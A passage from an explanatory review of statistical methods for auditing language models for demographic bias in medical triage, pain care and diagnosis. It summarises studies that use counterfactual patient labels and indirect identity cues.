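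The McNemar test checks for this imbalance. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, it calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(280-180)^2}{460} \approx 21.7$$

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance about 5% of the time, and one as large as 21.7 about three times in a million. The test ignores pairs that agree and doesn't need an estimate of the floor. The signed disparity, the average difference with its sign kept, is (180 − 280)/1,000, or −10 percentage points. This equals δ, not δ², so about 350 cases give an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 19,000 for the flip rate.

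When flips are few, the auditor should calculate an exact *p*-value by treating the direction of each flip as a coin toss. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. Four flips in the same direction give a two-sided *p*-value of 0.125, so an audit with only four flips cannot produce a significant result. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the exact test is too cautious and that a "mid-*p*" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, works better. For five flips in the same direction, the exact test gives 0.063 and the mid-*p* version gives 0.031.

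Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits of a model whose probability of answering yes shifted by 10 percentage points in every case. The exact test almost never detected the shift with 16 cases. It detected the shift in 15% of simulated audits with 50 cases, 44% with 100, and 94% with 300.

Measuring direction also has a weakness, because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose homelessness lowers the probability of an urgent level from 0.40 to 0.30 in half of the 1,000 cases and raises it from 0.30 to 0.40 in the other half. A model might do this if it treated homelessness as a danger in patients with infections and as a reason for suspicion in patients asking for pain relief. The first half then has 140 flips away from urgent and 90 toward it, and the second half has the reverse, for a total of 230 each way. The McNemar statistic is zero and the flip rate is again 46%, so an auditor using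 both measures would probably miss the effect, even though homelessness shifts the probability by ten points in every case. When Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated effects that cancelled like this, the test detected them in no more than about 5% of audits, even with 300 cases.

One remedy is to choose groups of cases in advance, such as infections and pain complaints, and test each group separately. The other is to run both versions of each case many times and estimate δ for each case. This takes a lot of computation, since detecting a ten-point difference in a single case requires about 350 runs of each version.

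### How large the floors are

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured floors by running sixteen invented vignettes through an agent that triaged the patient, ordered tests, reviewed the results, prescribed, and wrote up the visit. They ran each vignette ten times on their main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, without changing anything, and compared six yes-or-no decisions between each pair of runs. The decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, a floor of 8.7%. The floor ranged from 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, which may explain part of that decision's instability.

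They repeated the test on five other models, and the overall floors ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

| Model | Overall floor | Least stable decision | Overall floor at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | Controlled-drug caution, 17.9% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% | Controlled-drug caution, 20.0% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | Urgent triage level, 43.9% | 0% |
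| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | Urgent triage level, 26.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | Controlled-drug caution, 10.4% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | Referral, 44.4% | 2.7% |

Llama's choice between an urgent and a less urgent triage level was nearly as unstable as a coin toss, which would give 50%. Model size did not predict stability, since the two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, had the lowest and highest floors respectively. A low floor does not show that a model's advice is good, because the model can make the same mistake every time.

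Averaging instability over decisions or cases can hide where it occurs. On the main model, 75 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision gave the same result in all ten runs, so all the instability came from the other 21. An auditor therefore needs to measure a floor for each decision on the cases in the audit.

These figures come from particular set-ups and give only a rough idea of what a hospital would find. The study used only sixteen synthetic vignettes, and the 95% confidence interval for the main model's floor runs from 5.6% to 11.7%. An earlier attempt with four vignettes gave 13.6%. The researchers reached the two Claude models through software that did not expose the sampling settings, so they could not record them or independently confirm which model had answered. The other four were small, compressed models that ran on a laptop. Later decisions also depended on earlier ones,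 so the floor for a prescription includes instability from triage and testing.

Their pilot shows how easily random variation can be mistaken for bias. With four vignettes and one run per version, changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, while rerunning the original description changed 5 of 24. The researchers then found that two of the six changed decisions didn't come from matching prompts, because the model had declined one of the original prompts and they had reissued it with extra wording.

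### Ways to reduce the noise

Setting the temperature to zero removed the floor for three of the four laptop models. For gpt-oss-20b, which Bellibatlu and colleagues reached through a commercial service, it only lowered the floor from 10.0% to 2.4%.

Even where temperature zero works, it changes what the audit measures. In the triage example, the model would answer no to both versions because 0.40 and 0.30 are both below one half, so the flip rate would be zero despite the ten-point difference. A shift from 0.51 to 0.49, which hardly matters in ordinary use, would flip the decision every time. Temperature zero is the right setting for an audit only if the deployed tool also uses it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same advice for model testing in general and shows that lowering the temperature can triple the variation between questions.

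Taking a majority vote over several runs has a similar drawback. Voting over five runs reduced the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a fall of 39% (interval 18% to 64%). But voting also widens the gap between probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, which become about 0.32 and 0.16, and nearly erases the gap between 0.10 and 0.05, which become about 0.009 and 0.001. An auditor who uses voting is therefore testing a different tool from the deployed one, unless the deployed tool also uses voting.

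Reading the model's probabilities directly is better, where they are available. If the model's first token is its answer, the auditor can see 0.40 and 0.30 without sampling noise. Miller recommends this for tests in which the model answers without reasoning first. It doesn't work when the answer depends on a long written argument, because the argument may differ from run to run.

Probabilities can also reveal bias that doesn't show in the chosen answers. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) audited twelve models on standard tests of social bias. Eight were decision models, which pick from a fixed set of answers and attach probabilities instead of writing text, and four were ordinary language models. One commercial decision model chose "unknown", the correct answer, for 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, but it gave more of the remaining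 probability to stereotyped answers.

The same audit found that swapping the order of the answer options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model. Rerunning a prompt cannot detect this, because a model could have a floor of zero and still choose a triage level partly by its place in the list. An auditor should therefore also vary the order of the options, using the same order for both versions of a case. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also note that four earlier bias audits of decision models disagreed partly because they measured bias in different ways.

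### Why the case is the unit of analysis

Running sixteen vignettes ten times each produces 160 responses about only sixteen patients. Responses to the same vignette resemble each other, so treating all 160 as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the usual correction. With *m* responses per case and a correlation of ρ between responses to the same case, *n* responses carry as much information as

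$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If ρ is 0.8, the 160 responses are worth about 20. The loss can be large in practice. On one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that ignoring the grouping made the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average, look three times too small.

The simplest solution is to average the runs of each version within a case, subtract one average from the other, and treat the resulting differences as the data. If there are *n* cases and *K* runs of each version, the variance of the overall average is

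$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\delta_i) + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the true difference in case *i* and σ² is the average variance that sampling adds to the difference between one run of each version. More runs shrink only the second term, while more cases shrink both. In a simpler example of Miller's, which scores one model on a set of questions, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few runs per case, an auditor does better to write new cases.

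Young and Matthews faced this limit. Their first study compared each patient identity with a White man in 30 or 60 pairs of responses, but all the pairs came from six cases. They used a sign-flip test, which reverses the signs of the differences in every combination and counts how often the average is as large as the real one. Six cases allow only 64 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/64, or 0.031. With seven identities to compare, even a perfectly consistent effect could not have stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. Their second study therefore relied mainly on 50 cases written by a clinician.

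### The smallest difference an audit could find

An audit that finds nothing should state what it could have found. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time:

$$\text{MDD} = 2.80 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the case differences and *n* is the number of cases. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the two-sided 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection.

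In the triage example with one run per version, *s* is about 0.67. An audit with 50 cases could then reliably detect a difference as small as about 27 percentage points, compared with 10 points for 350 cases and 6 points for 1,000. Many published audits have fewer than 100 cases, and any that used one run per version could easily have missed a 10-point gap in a decision this unstable.

Less variable answers and repeated runs make *s* smaller. In the 50-case study by Young and Matthews, with three runs per version, the minimum detectable difference was at most 0.18 points on the 0–10 pain scale and 9 percentage points for offering an opioid.

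A very small minimum detectable difference needs checking, because it doesn't always mean the test is sensitive. Llama 3.3 70B offered an opioid in every response, so its minimum detectable difference was zero, but the cases may have been too clear-cut for any bias to show.

### Showing that a difference is small

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that there were too few cases to detect one. An equivalence test addresses this by checking whether the difference lies within a margin, the largest difference that the auditor would accept as harmless. It combines two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference below the negative margin and one to rule out a difference above the positive margin. At the usual 5% level, the result passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. An estimated gap of −2 percentage points with a 90% interval from −7 to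 +3 would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5.

Whether a model passes the test depends on the margin. Young and Matthews used a margin of one point for pain ratings, half the change considered clinically important in studies of chronic pain. Yet the medical trainees with more false beliefs in the study by Hoffman and colleagues rated the Black patient's pain only about half a point lower. With enough cases, a model that reproduced this gap would pass the one-point test. Young and Matthews call their margin generous and also report results for tighter ones. In the 50-case study, all 238 comparisons of pain ratings passed at half a point and 237 passed at a quarter of a point, which is good evidence against a gap of the size Hoffman and colleagues found.

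Their opioid results were weaker. With a margin of 10 percentage points, 229 of the 238 comparisons of opioid offers passed, but with a margin of 5 points only 170 did. Ten points is a wide margin, since the gap between women and men in the emergency-department cohort they cite was 11. The six-case study found no difference in opioid decisions, but it did not show that the decisions were equal. No model passed the ten-point test for strong opioids across all the identities, and the data could not exclude differences of about 20 points.

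An auditor should fix the margin before seeing the results, because almost any finding will pass if the margin is wide enough. Ideally, the margin should come from clinicians and patients, who can judge how large a gap in pain relief or waiting time would matter.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Audits usually compare several groups on several decisions, often for several models. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 64%.

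The Holm procedure keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The auditor sorts the *p*-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. In the six-case study, one model gave higher pain ratings to patients with Hispanic women's names, with a *p*-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.103 after correction for seven comparisons.

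The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the reported findings to 5%. With *m* tests, the auditor finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, then reports the results with the *k* smallest *p*-values.

Whether a result counts as statistically significant can depend on which tests the auditor groups together when correcting for multiple comparisons. In their second study, Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, of which 25 had uncorrected *p*-values below 0.05. None remained significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure over the whole set, but six did under the Holm procedure within groups of seven. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects over every comparison the user has run, so users cannot correct over only a favorable subset.

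Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects harder to detect. If only one of 1,386 comparisons reflects a real effect, its *p*-value may have to fall below about 0.00004 to count as significant. It is better to name one or two main comparisons in advance, such as urgent triage for homeless patients, and treat the rest as exploratory.

An auditor also should not count agreement between comparisons as extra evidence when the comparisons share a reference patient. If the reference is the White man and the model happens to give him an unusually low pain rating in one run, all seven other patients will seem to have received higher ratings.

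### Choosing a metric

No single metric is enough. For most audits, the best main result is the signed disparity with its confidence interval, reported alongside the flip rate and both floors to show how unstable the decisions are. The metrics in the last two rows of the table require a clinician's judgment or a record of what the patient needed, as well as the model's answers.

| Metric | What it detects | What it misses | Data it needs |
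|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Any difference between the two decisions, including chance differences | Direction, and most small effects | One run of each version |
| Instability floor | Changes that occur when the prompt stays the same | Any effect of the social detail, and consistent mistakes | Repeated runs of both versions |
| Flip rate minus the mean floor | Effects in either direction, even if they cancel on average | Small effects, because it measures δ² | Repeated runs of both versions and very many cases |
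| Signed disparity, with a McNemar test for yes-or-no decisions | A shift that mostly favours one group | Opposite effects that cancel | One run of each version and, usually, hundreds of cases |
| Difference within one case | Which cases the social detail affects | Small effects, unless there are hundreds of runs | Many runs of both versions of each case |
| Difference in token probabilities | Shifts too small to change the chosen answer | Effects that arise during written reasoning | Access to probabilities and a model that answers directly |
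| Equivalence test | Average differences small enough to fall within the margin | Harm smaller than the margin, and effects that cancel | A margin fixed in advance and enough cases |
| Flip rate within the acceptable-action band | Unequal choices between defensible decisions | Dangerous decisions outside the band | Bands that clinicians have approved |
| Under-triage and calibration by group | Unequal errors and unequally reliable risk scores | Bias in the reference standard itself | Correct triage levels or patient outcomes |

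## Experiments that state the patient's identity or circumstances

The most direct way to test a model is to write a social fact about the patient, such as "Black", "homeless" or "uninsured", into the case. These experiments have produced conflicting results. In one large study, models recommended mental-health assessments for homeless and transgender patients when physicians saw no reason for them. In a later audit of pain care, the patient's race and sex made almost no difference.

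### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, published that study in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's own summary, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, TechTarget reports, and one of the 32 versions of each case had no social label and served as the control.

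The preprint, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives detailed effect sizes for a smaller design with 500 synthetic vignettes, 23 labels and a control. Each model answered four multiple-choice questions about each version of a vignette, giving 432,000 answers in total.

| Question | Example of a large difference from the unlabelled case | Average difference, lowest to highest model |
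|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | Homeless patients, Gemma 2 9B: +5.6 percentage points | 0.7% to 2.3% |
| How much testing, from none to CT or MRI? | High-income patients, Qwen2 72B: +0.22 of a step on a four-step scale | 0.3% to 1.2% |
| What level of care, from outpatient to intensive care? | Homeless patients, Phi-3.5 mini: +0.23 of a step on a four-step scale | 1.0% to 2.4% |
| Does the patient need a mental-health assessment? | Homeless patients, GPT-4o: +84 percentage points | 2.2% to 25.0% |

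The last column averages the size of the difference over all 23 groups and ignores its direction. The mental-health effects are far larger than the others. GPT-4o recommended an assessment for 84 more of every 100 homeless patients than of unlabelled ones. (The preprint also describes this as a 73.3% increase, apparently because it calculates percentages on a scale that starts at 1.)

The effects on urgency were real but small. Across all nine models, Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to get an urgent rating than unlabelled patients. High-income patients got more advanced testing and low-income patients got less. The difference for Qwen2 72B could mean that 22 in 100 high-income patients moved up one level, such as from an X-ray to a CT scan.

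Omar and colleagues calculated an invasiveness score from the models' answers on urgency, testing and level of care. None of the four questions in the preprint asked about a particular procedure, although summaries of the study often mention "invasive" care. The models were more likely to recommend admission for homeless, Black, Arab, Middle Eastern and transgender patients, and less likely to recommend it for students and middle-income patients.

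Two physicians reviewed the cases in which at least five of the nine models switched to recommending a mental-health assessment after a label was added, and found no clinical reason for the assessment. In one case, a 45-year-old had back pain after lifting a heavy box. The models recommended an assessment if the patient was described as gay, bisexual or transgender, but also if the patient was described as heterosexual. The same happened in three of the four other published examples. Part of the effect may therefore come from mentioning sexual orientation at all. A clinician who sees it in a note on back pain may wonder why it was included, and a model could have learned from real notes that such details usually matter. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models still recommended assessments about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and other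 sexual and gender minorities) than for heterosexual ones.

The preprint's pooled analysis compares 23 groups on four questions, which makes 92 comparisons, so four or five would probably look significant by chance. The small urgency effects, with *p*-values of about 0.02, are therefore weak evidence on their own. The mental-health effects are much too large to be explained by chance. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the main patterns in the journal version remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and some LGBTQIA+ groups received mental-health recommendations at six to seven times the comparison rate. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, another summary of the journal version, adds that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

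### The same design in other specialties

Members of the same group have since applied this design to newer models and other medical problems. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency vignettes and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in every case, whatever the symptoms, compared with 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups with GPT-4o.

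Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 invented cases of digestive complaints. They reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a recommendation (the probability that it is made divided by the probability that it isn't) with and without the label. For mental-health referral, the ratio was 1.63 for homeless Black patients, 1.50 for Black transgender women and 1.49 for low-income patients. A ratio of 1.63 would raise a 20% referral rate to about 29%, a meaningful change but far smaller than GPT-4o's response to homelessness in the emergency cases.

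The direction of the difference can also reverse. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 emergency cases of dizziness and ran each item ten times. The models referred some marginalised groups for mental-health care less often than the control patients, mostly in the ambiguous cases. Because these studies share researchers and a pipeline, their agreement on other points is weaker evidence than independent replication would be.

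McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote clear and ambiguous descriptions of possible anorexia nervosa, placed a line about the patient's demographics above each one, and asked ten model configurations for a single diagnosis. In the clear cases, the models nearly always diagnosed anorexia, regardless of demographics. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 71% of Latine patients, 62% of Black patients and 25% of White patients. The odds ratio for Black compared with White patients was 6.09.

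The sixfold difference between Black and White patients comes from women. None of the 720 answers about White women was depression, whereas the published rates imply that roughly nine in ten Black women received that diagnosis. The 25% rate for White patients comes entirely from White men, about half of whom were diagnosed with depression. Among men, Black patients were less likely than White patients to get the diagnosis (odds ratio 0.48). It is odd that ten models that often disagreed never diagnosed depression in a White woman, so someone should check that the clinical text was identical across the groups before relying on the size of these effects. The contrast between clear and ambiguous cases is more believable because it fits the dizziness results.

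### Race and sex in pain care

Evidence that clinicians treat patients unequally is strongest for pain, but most recent audits have not found that models take Black patients' pain less seriously. Young, Enichen and colleagues rewrote 40 real cases with every combination of race and sex in *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* (2024). Neither GPT-4 nor Gemini changed its pain ratings or opioid recommendations in response. The study did not report how large a difference it could have missed.

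Young and Matthews addressed that gap in November 2026 by testing 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. They used six cases drafted with a language model and 50 from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. Each Q-Pain case ends by asking whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high. Logé and colleagues released Q-Pain in 2021 and found differences in treatment by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Young and Matthews described each patient as a man or woman of one of four races and compared the answers with those for a White man.

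None of Young and Matthews's 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction across the whole study. Pain ratings were equivalent within one point out of ten, but the results for opioid decisions were less conclusive. Six results remained significant after correction within smaller groups of comparisons, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than White men's. With reasoning turned on, it also offered opioids about 10 percentage points more often to Black men and women. Young and Matthews suggest that alignment training may teach models to be careful when a prompt states the patient's race, but they did not test this.

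They also ran a version in which a name replaced the explicit label. The Q-Pain cases used ten names per identity but kept the pronouns, so they still stated the patient's sex. The six-case set used two names per identity. They expected lower pain ratings and fewer strong opioids for patients with Black or Hispanic names, but no model showed this pattern. In the six-case set, Gemma 3 rated pain slightly higher for all seven other identities than for White men, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men. Other patients scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker on average but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker might have reported a bias against White men.

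The models differed far more from one another. For the White man in the Q-Pain cases, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 in 93%. Gemma 3 also recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when Young and Matthews ran it through an online service instead of as a compressed copy on their own computer. Switching models or hosting services may therefore change patients' treatment more than any identity label did in this audit, and a hospital that switches can't assume that an audit of the old set-up covers the new one.

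Parts of the test had little chance of detecting bias. In a pilot, the vignette stated the patient's own pain score, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses. Young and Matthews removed the score, but the remaining clinical details explained 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings on Q-Pain. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they had little room to offer one more often to anyone else. The expert's answer was a low dose of the opioid in all 50 cases, so the audit cannot show whether models withhold opioids fairly when they should withhold them.

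A larger pain study, *LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3.4 million model responses about patients with and without cancer and reached a different conclusion. The models often recommended more or stronger opioids for patients labelled homeless, Black or LGBTQIA+, while also rating them as high risk. For Black patients, this is the same direction as the few differences that Young and Matthews found. Neither study supports the prediction that models will copy clinicians by giving Black patients less pain relief.

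### Triage of children

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026), the third large audit, tested a wider range of circumstances. Ten open models assigned ESI levels to 352 real visits to a children's emergency department. The researchers added one line of context at a time and compared the new level with the one the model gave for the note alone. They report full results by variable for two models, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and a version they had trained further on triage cases. The table shows the percentage of children whose level changed, by direction.

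| Added line | Original model: less urgent | Original model: more urgent | Trained model: less urgent | Trained model: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6 | 15.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| No insurance | 14.5 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Speaks English | 14.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
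| Understands the condition clearly | 18.5 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Limited understanding | 4.5 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| No history of substance use | 10.8 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Active substance-use disorder | 19.9 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Comparing only how often answers changed would miss the effect of housing. Stating that housing was stable changed the original model's answer for 18.8% of the children, and stating that it was unstable changed it for 18.2%. Nearly all the changes for stable housing were toward less urgent care, while most of those for unstable housing were toward more urgent care.

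Adding ordinary facts, such as having insurance or speaking English, also led the model to rate many children as less urgent. The model may have treated any reassuring detail as a sign that the child was less ill, or the extra line itself may have changed the rating. Aljohani and colleagues did not test an irrelevant line of similar length, so their audit can't separate these explanations. Comparing the two values of each variable is therefore safer than comparing either one with the note without the added line.

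On that comparison, the original model treated most of the disadvantaged groups in the table as more urgent than their counterparts, but substance use was an exception. The model lowered the urgency of 19.9% of children when the note mentioned an active substance use disorder and 10.8% when the note ruled one out. This is the most worrying result in the table, because a child whose symptoms haven't changed would wait longer.

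Further training made the model much steadier and reversed the pattern for substance use. Most of the remaining differences are small enough that a few patients could account for them, since 1.4% of 352 is five children. But when the note mentioned an overnight or weekend surge in patients, which doesn't make a child less ill, the trained model lowered the urgency of 10.5% of the children.

A model could also appear fair by ignoring everything in the added line. To check for this, Aljohani and colleagues added clinical facts that should change the urgency level. The trained model raised the urgency of every case when the added fact was that the child was having a seizure, and of 90% of cases when it was severe pain that nothing would soothe. This is good evidence that the model still responded to medical facts, but not that its levels were right, because it was trained on levels assigned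 by nurses and could have learned any bias in them.

The trained model also did well on a second set of 245 handbook-style vignettes. But its training data also included 245 handbook-style vignettes, possibly the same ones, so this result may be weak evidence of how it would handle new cases. Larger models were not generally more consistent. GPT-OSS-120B and MedGemma-27B-IT, a model built for medicine, each changed its answers in about 41% of tests.

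### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree much less when compared on the same attributes. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex. In the Mount Sinai preprint, the largest effects came from homelessness, sexual orientation and gender identity, while race changed urgency by less than two percentage points on average. The pain audit therefore does not contradict the mental-health findings, which concern different patients and a different decision.

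The decision the model is asked to make probably matters just as much. A broken femur gives a model strong reasons to rate pain highly, whoever the patient is, but a note about back pain gives it almost no basis for deciding on a mental-health assessment, so a label can change the answer. Similarly, in the eating-disorder study, the demographic line had no visible effect until the symptoms became ambiguous.

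Statistical power explains why a small effect could appear in one study and not in another. Omar and colleagues designed the study in their preprint to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points around a 50% baseline, then doubled the number of cases and pooled nine models. In the 50-case pain study, the smallest detectable difference in opioid offers varied by model and was as large as 9 points. That study would have missed a racial effect of 1.5 points but would have detected one close to 84 points.

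Omar and colleagues ran each prompt once and acknowledge that they did not control for variation between runs, so their preprint has no instability floor. Random variation can't explain a consistent shift of tens of points in an average over 500 cases, because it pushes answers in both directions. It could affect the reviews of selected cases, because some of those answers would have changed on a second run anyway. Aljohani and colleagues ran their prompts five times. Seven of the ten models gave identical answers every time, and the researchers excluded one that almost never did. The rates in their table are therefore not sampling noise, although a small influence may have been enough to change the answer of a model close to the line between two levels.

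The newest models have not clearly done better. The change from GPT-3 to current models may have removed the older gaps in pain treatment, but GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o on the emergency cases. Young and Matthews also tested smaller or older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, not the companies' best. Model generation alone therefore can't explain the disagreement.

Restricting a model to fixed answers may make effects look larger. A model that must name one diagnosis can't list both anorexia and depression as plausible, so a slight change in how it weighs them can reverse its answer. McCalla and colleagues raise this concern about their own study. But the pain audit also used short, fixed answers and found almost no disparity, so the format alone doesn't create one. How the question is asked may also matter. Young and Matthews cite an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which switching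 between rating applicants and ranking them changed the results about as much as the applicants' names did.

The most likely explanation is that labels matter most when the case leaves the decision open, and that some labels matter much more than others. No study has yet tested this by using the same models, labels and cases to compare decisions that the case settles with decisions that it leaves open.

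### When more care is not better care

A model that gives homeless or transgender patients more urgent care and more admissions may be partly right to do so. A man with pneumonia who sleeps in his car may need a hospital bed because he has nowhere to recover. But his housing affects where he should be treated, while an ESI level measures how soon he needs to be seen. If he moves up the queue without a medical reason, someone sicker may have to wait.

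Unneeded care can also harm the patient who receives it. Hospital stays expose people to infections and cost them wages, and an uninsured patient may get a large bill. A clinician who later sees an unnecessary mental-health referral in the record may blame chest pain on anxiety and miss a heart attack. Omar and colleagues warn about misdiagnosis and lost trust.

Stronger opioids also carry a risk. In the study of cancer and non-cancer pain, the same models recommended more opioids for some groups and rated those groups as high risk. The extra opioids could be dangerous if the risk ratings were right, while wrong ratings could make the next prescriber suspicious of the patient.

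The income findings also need careful interpretation. More CT scans for wealthy patients could lead to earlier diagnosis or needless radiation. To tell which, an auditor would need clinicians to judge what each patient needed.

### Whether asking for fairness helps

There is little evidence on fairness prompts. Omar and colleagues took 40 cases in which GPT-4o had recommended a mental-health assessment only for the labelled patient, and confronted the model about possible bias. It reversed its recommendation in 20 of the 30 cases where it had cited the patient's identity as a reason, and in 4 of the 10 where it had not. UCSF's summary gives 67%, which matches the 20 of 30, as the share of GPT-4o cases in which prompting reduced bias.

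The 67% figure makes confronting the model sound more effective than it is. It matches the share reversed among the 30 openly biased cases, while the share for all 40 was 60%. Omar and colleagues had also picked cases in which the model had already given the suspect answer, so some answers might have changed on a simple rerun. Models often back down when challenged, and they did not test whether GPT-4o would also have abandoned a correct recommendation. In practice, a clinician would have to notice the problem before confronting the model.

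Aljohani and colleagues used a prompt that told every model to judge only the clinical facts and to ignore race, language, insurance, housing and other listed circumstances. The original Qwen2.5-7B still changed its answer in 19% of the tests that added race or language. The instruction may have prevented some changes, but the researchers never ran the same cases without it to find out.

An earlier review by Omar and colleagues described prompt changes as promising, and Mount Sinai lists them as a subject for future research. In the missing experiment, an auditor would run both versions of each case with and without an instruction to avoid bias, and include some cases in which the social fact *should* change the advice. These cases matter because such instructions made models overlook real differences between groups in tests by Wang and colleagues outside medicine. An instruction that stops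 needless psychiatric referrals for homeless patients might also stop a model from asking where they will keep their insulin.

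## Experiments that only hint at identity

Real notes and messages seldom state a patient's race or income, but a name, a dialect or a nurse's choice of words can suggest either. Models may also answer more carefully when a prompt states race outright, though Young and Matthews found no hidden bias when they replaced labels with names in their pain audit.

Other audits have used indirect cues besides names, changing the patient's dialect, spelling, tone or earlier conversation, or the wording of the medical record. Indirect cues are more realistic than labels but harder to interpret, because each one changes something besides the patient's apparent identity.

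### Four signals for the same group

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four kinds of demographic cue on the same questions. They audited general advice on health, salaries and the law, not clinical tools. In a typical health question, a user has had unexplained weight loss for two days and asks whether to see a doctor. The model must answer yes or no, and the right answer doesn't depend on race. In a separate test, the researchers asked each model to guess the user's race.

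| Cue | How the prompt carries it | Share of Black-cued prompts for which GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | A line of stored "memory" that states the user's race | 99.3% |
| First name | A line of stored "memory" that gives the name | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names |
| Dialect | The question rewritten in African American Vernacular English | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | A real user's exchange with a chatbot, placed before the question | About 0.2% |

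The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. For each question, they measured how far each cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue, then correlated these shifts between cues. The correlation was 0.99 between different lists of names, 0.84 between names and explicit labels, about 0.7 between earlier conversations and the other cues, and 0.49 between dialect and the other cues.

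Shifts for Black and White users under the same kind of cue had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for users of the same race under different kinds of cue. The kind of cue therefore mattered more than race. The models could still be unfair, because a constant gap between the races doesn't affect the correlation. If a cue always lowered the chance of a yes by five points more for Black users than for White users, the correlation would still be 1.

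The measured racial gap also depended on the cue. For GPT-5.2's health answers, the ratio of Black to White users' "yes" rates ranged from 0.993 to 1.077. Black users appeared slightly less likely than White users to be told to seek care when one cue was used, and almost 8% more likely when another was used. Tonneau and colleagues found clear reversals of this kind in eight of the nine combinations of model and task.

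They also calculated that an audit with a single cue would disagree with the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. They treat these as the rates at which such an audit would get the direction wrong. That claim is too strong because the majority of cues isn't necessarily right, and some of the disagreements are between a small gap and no gap.

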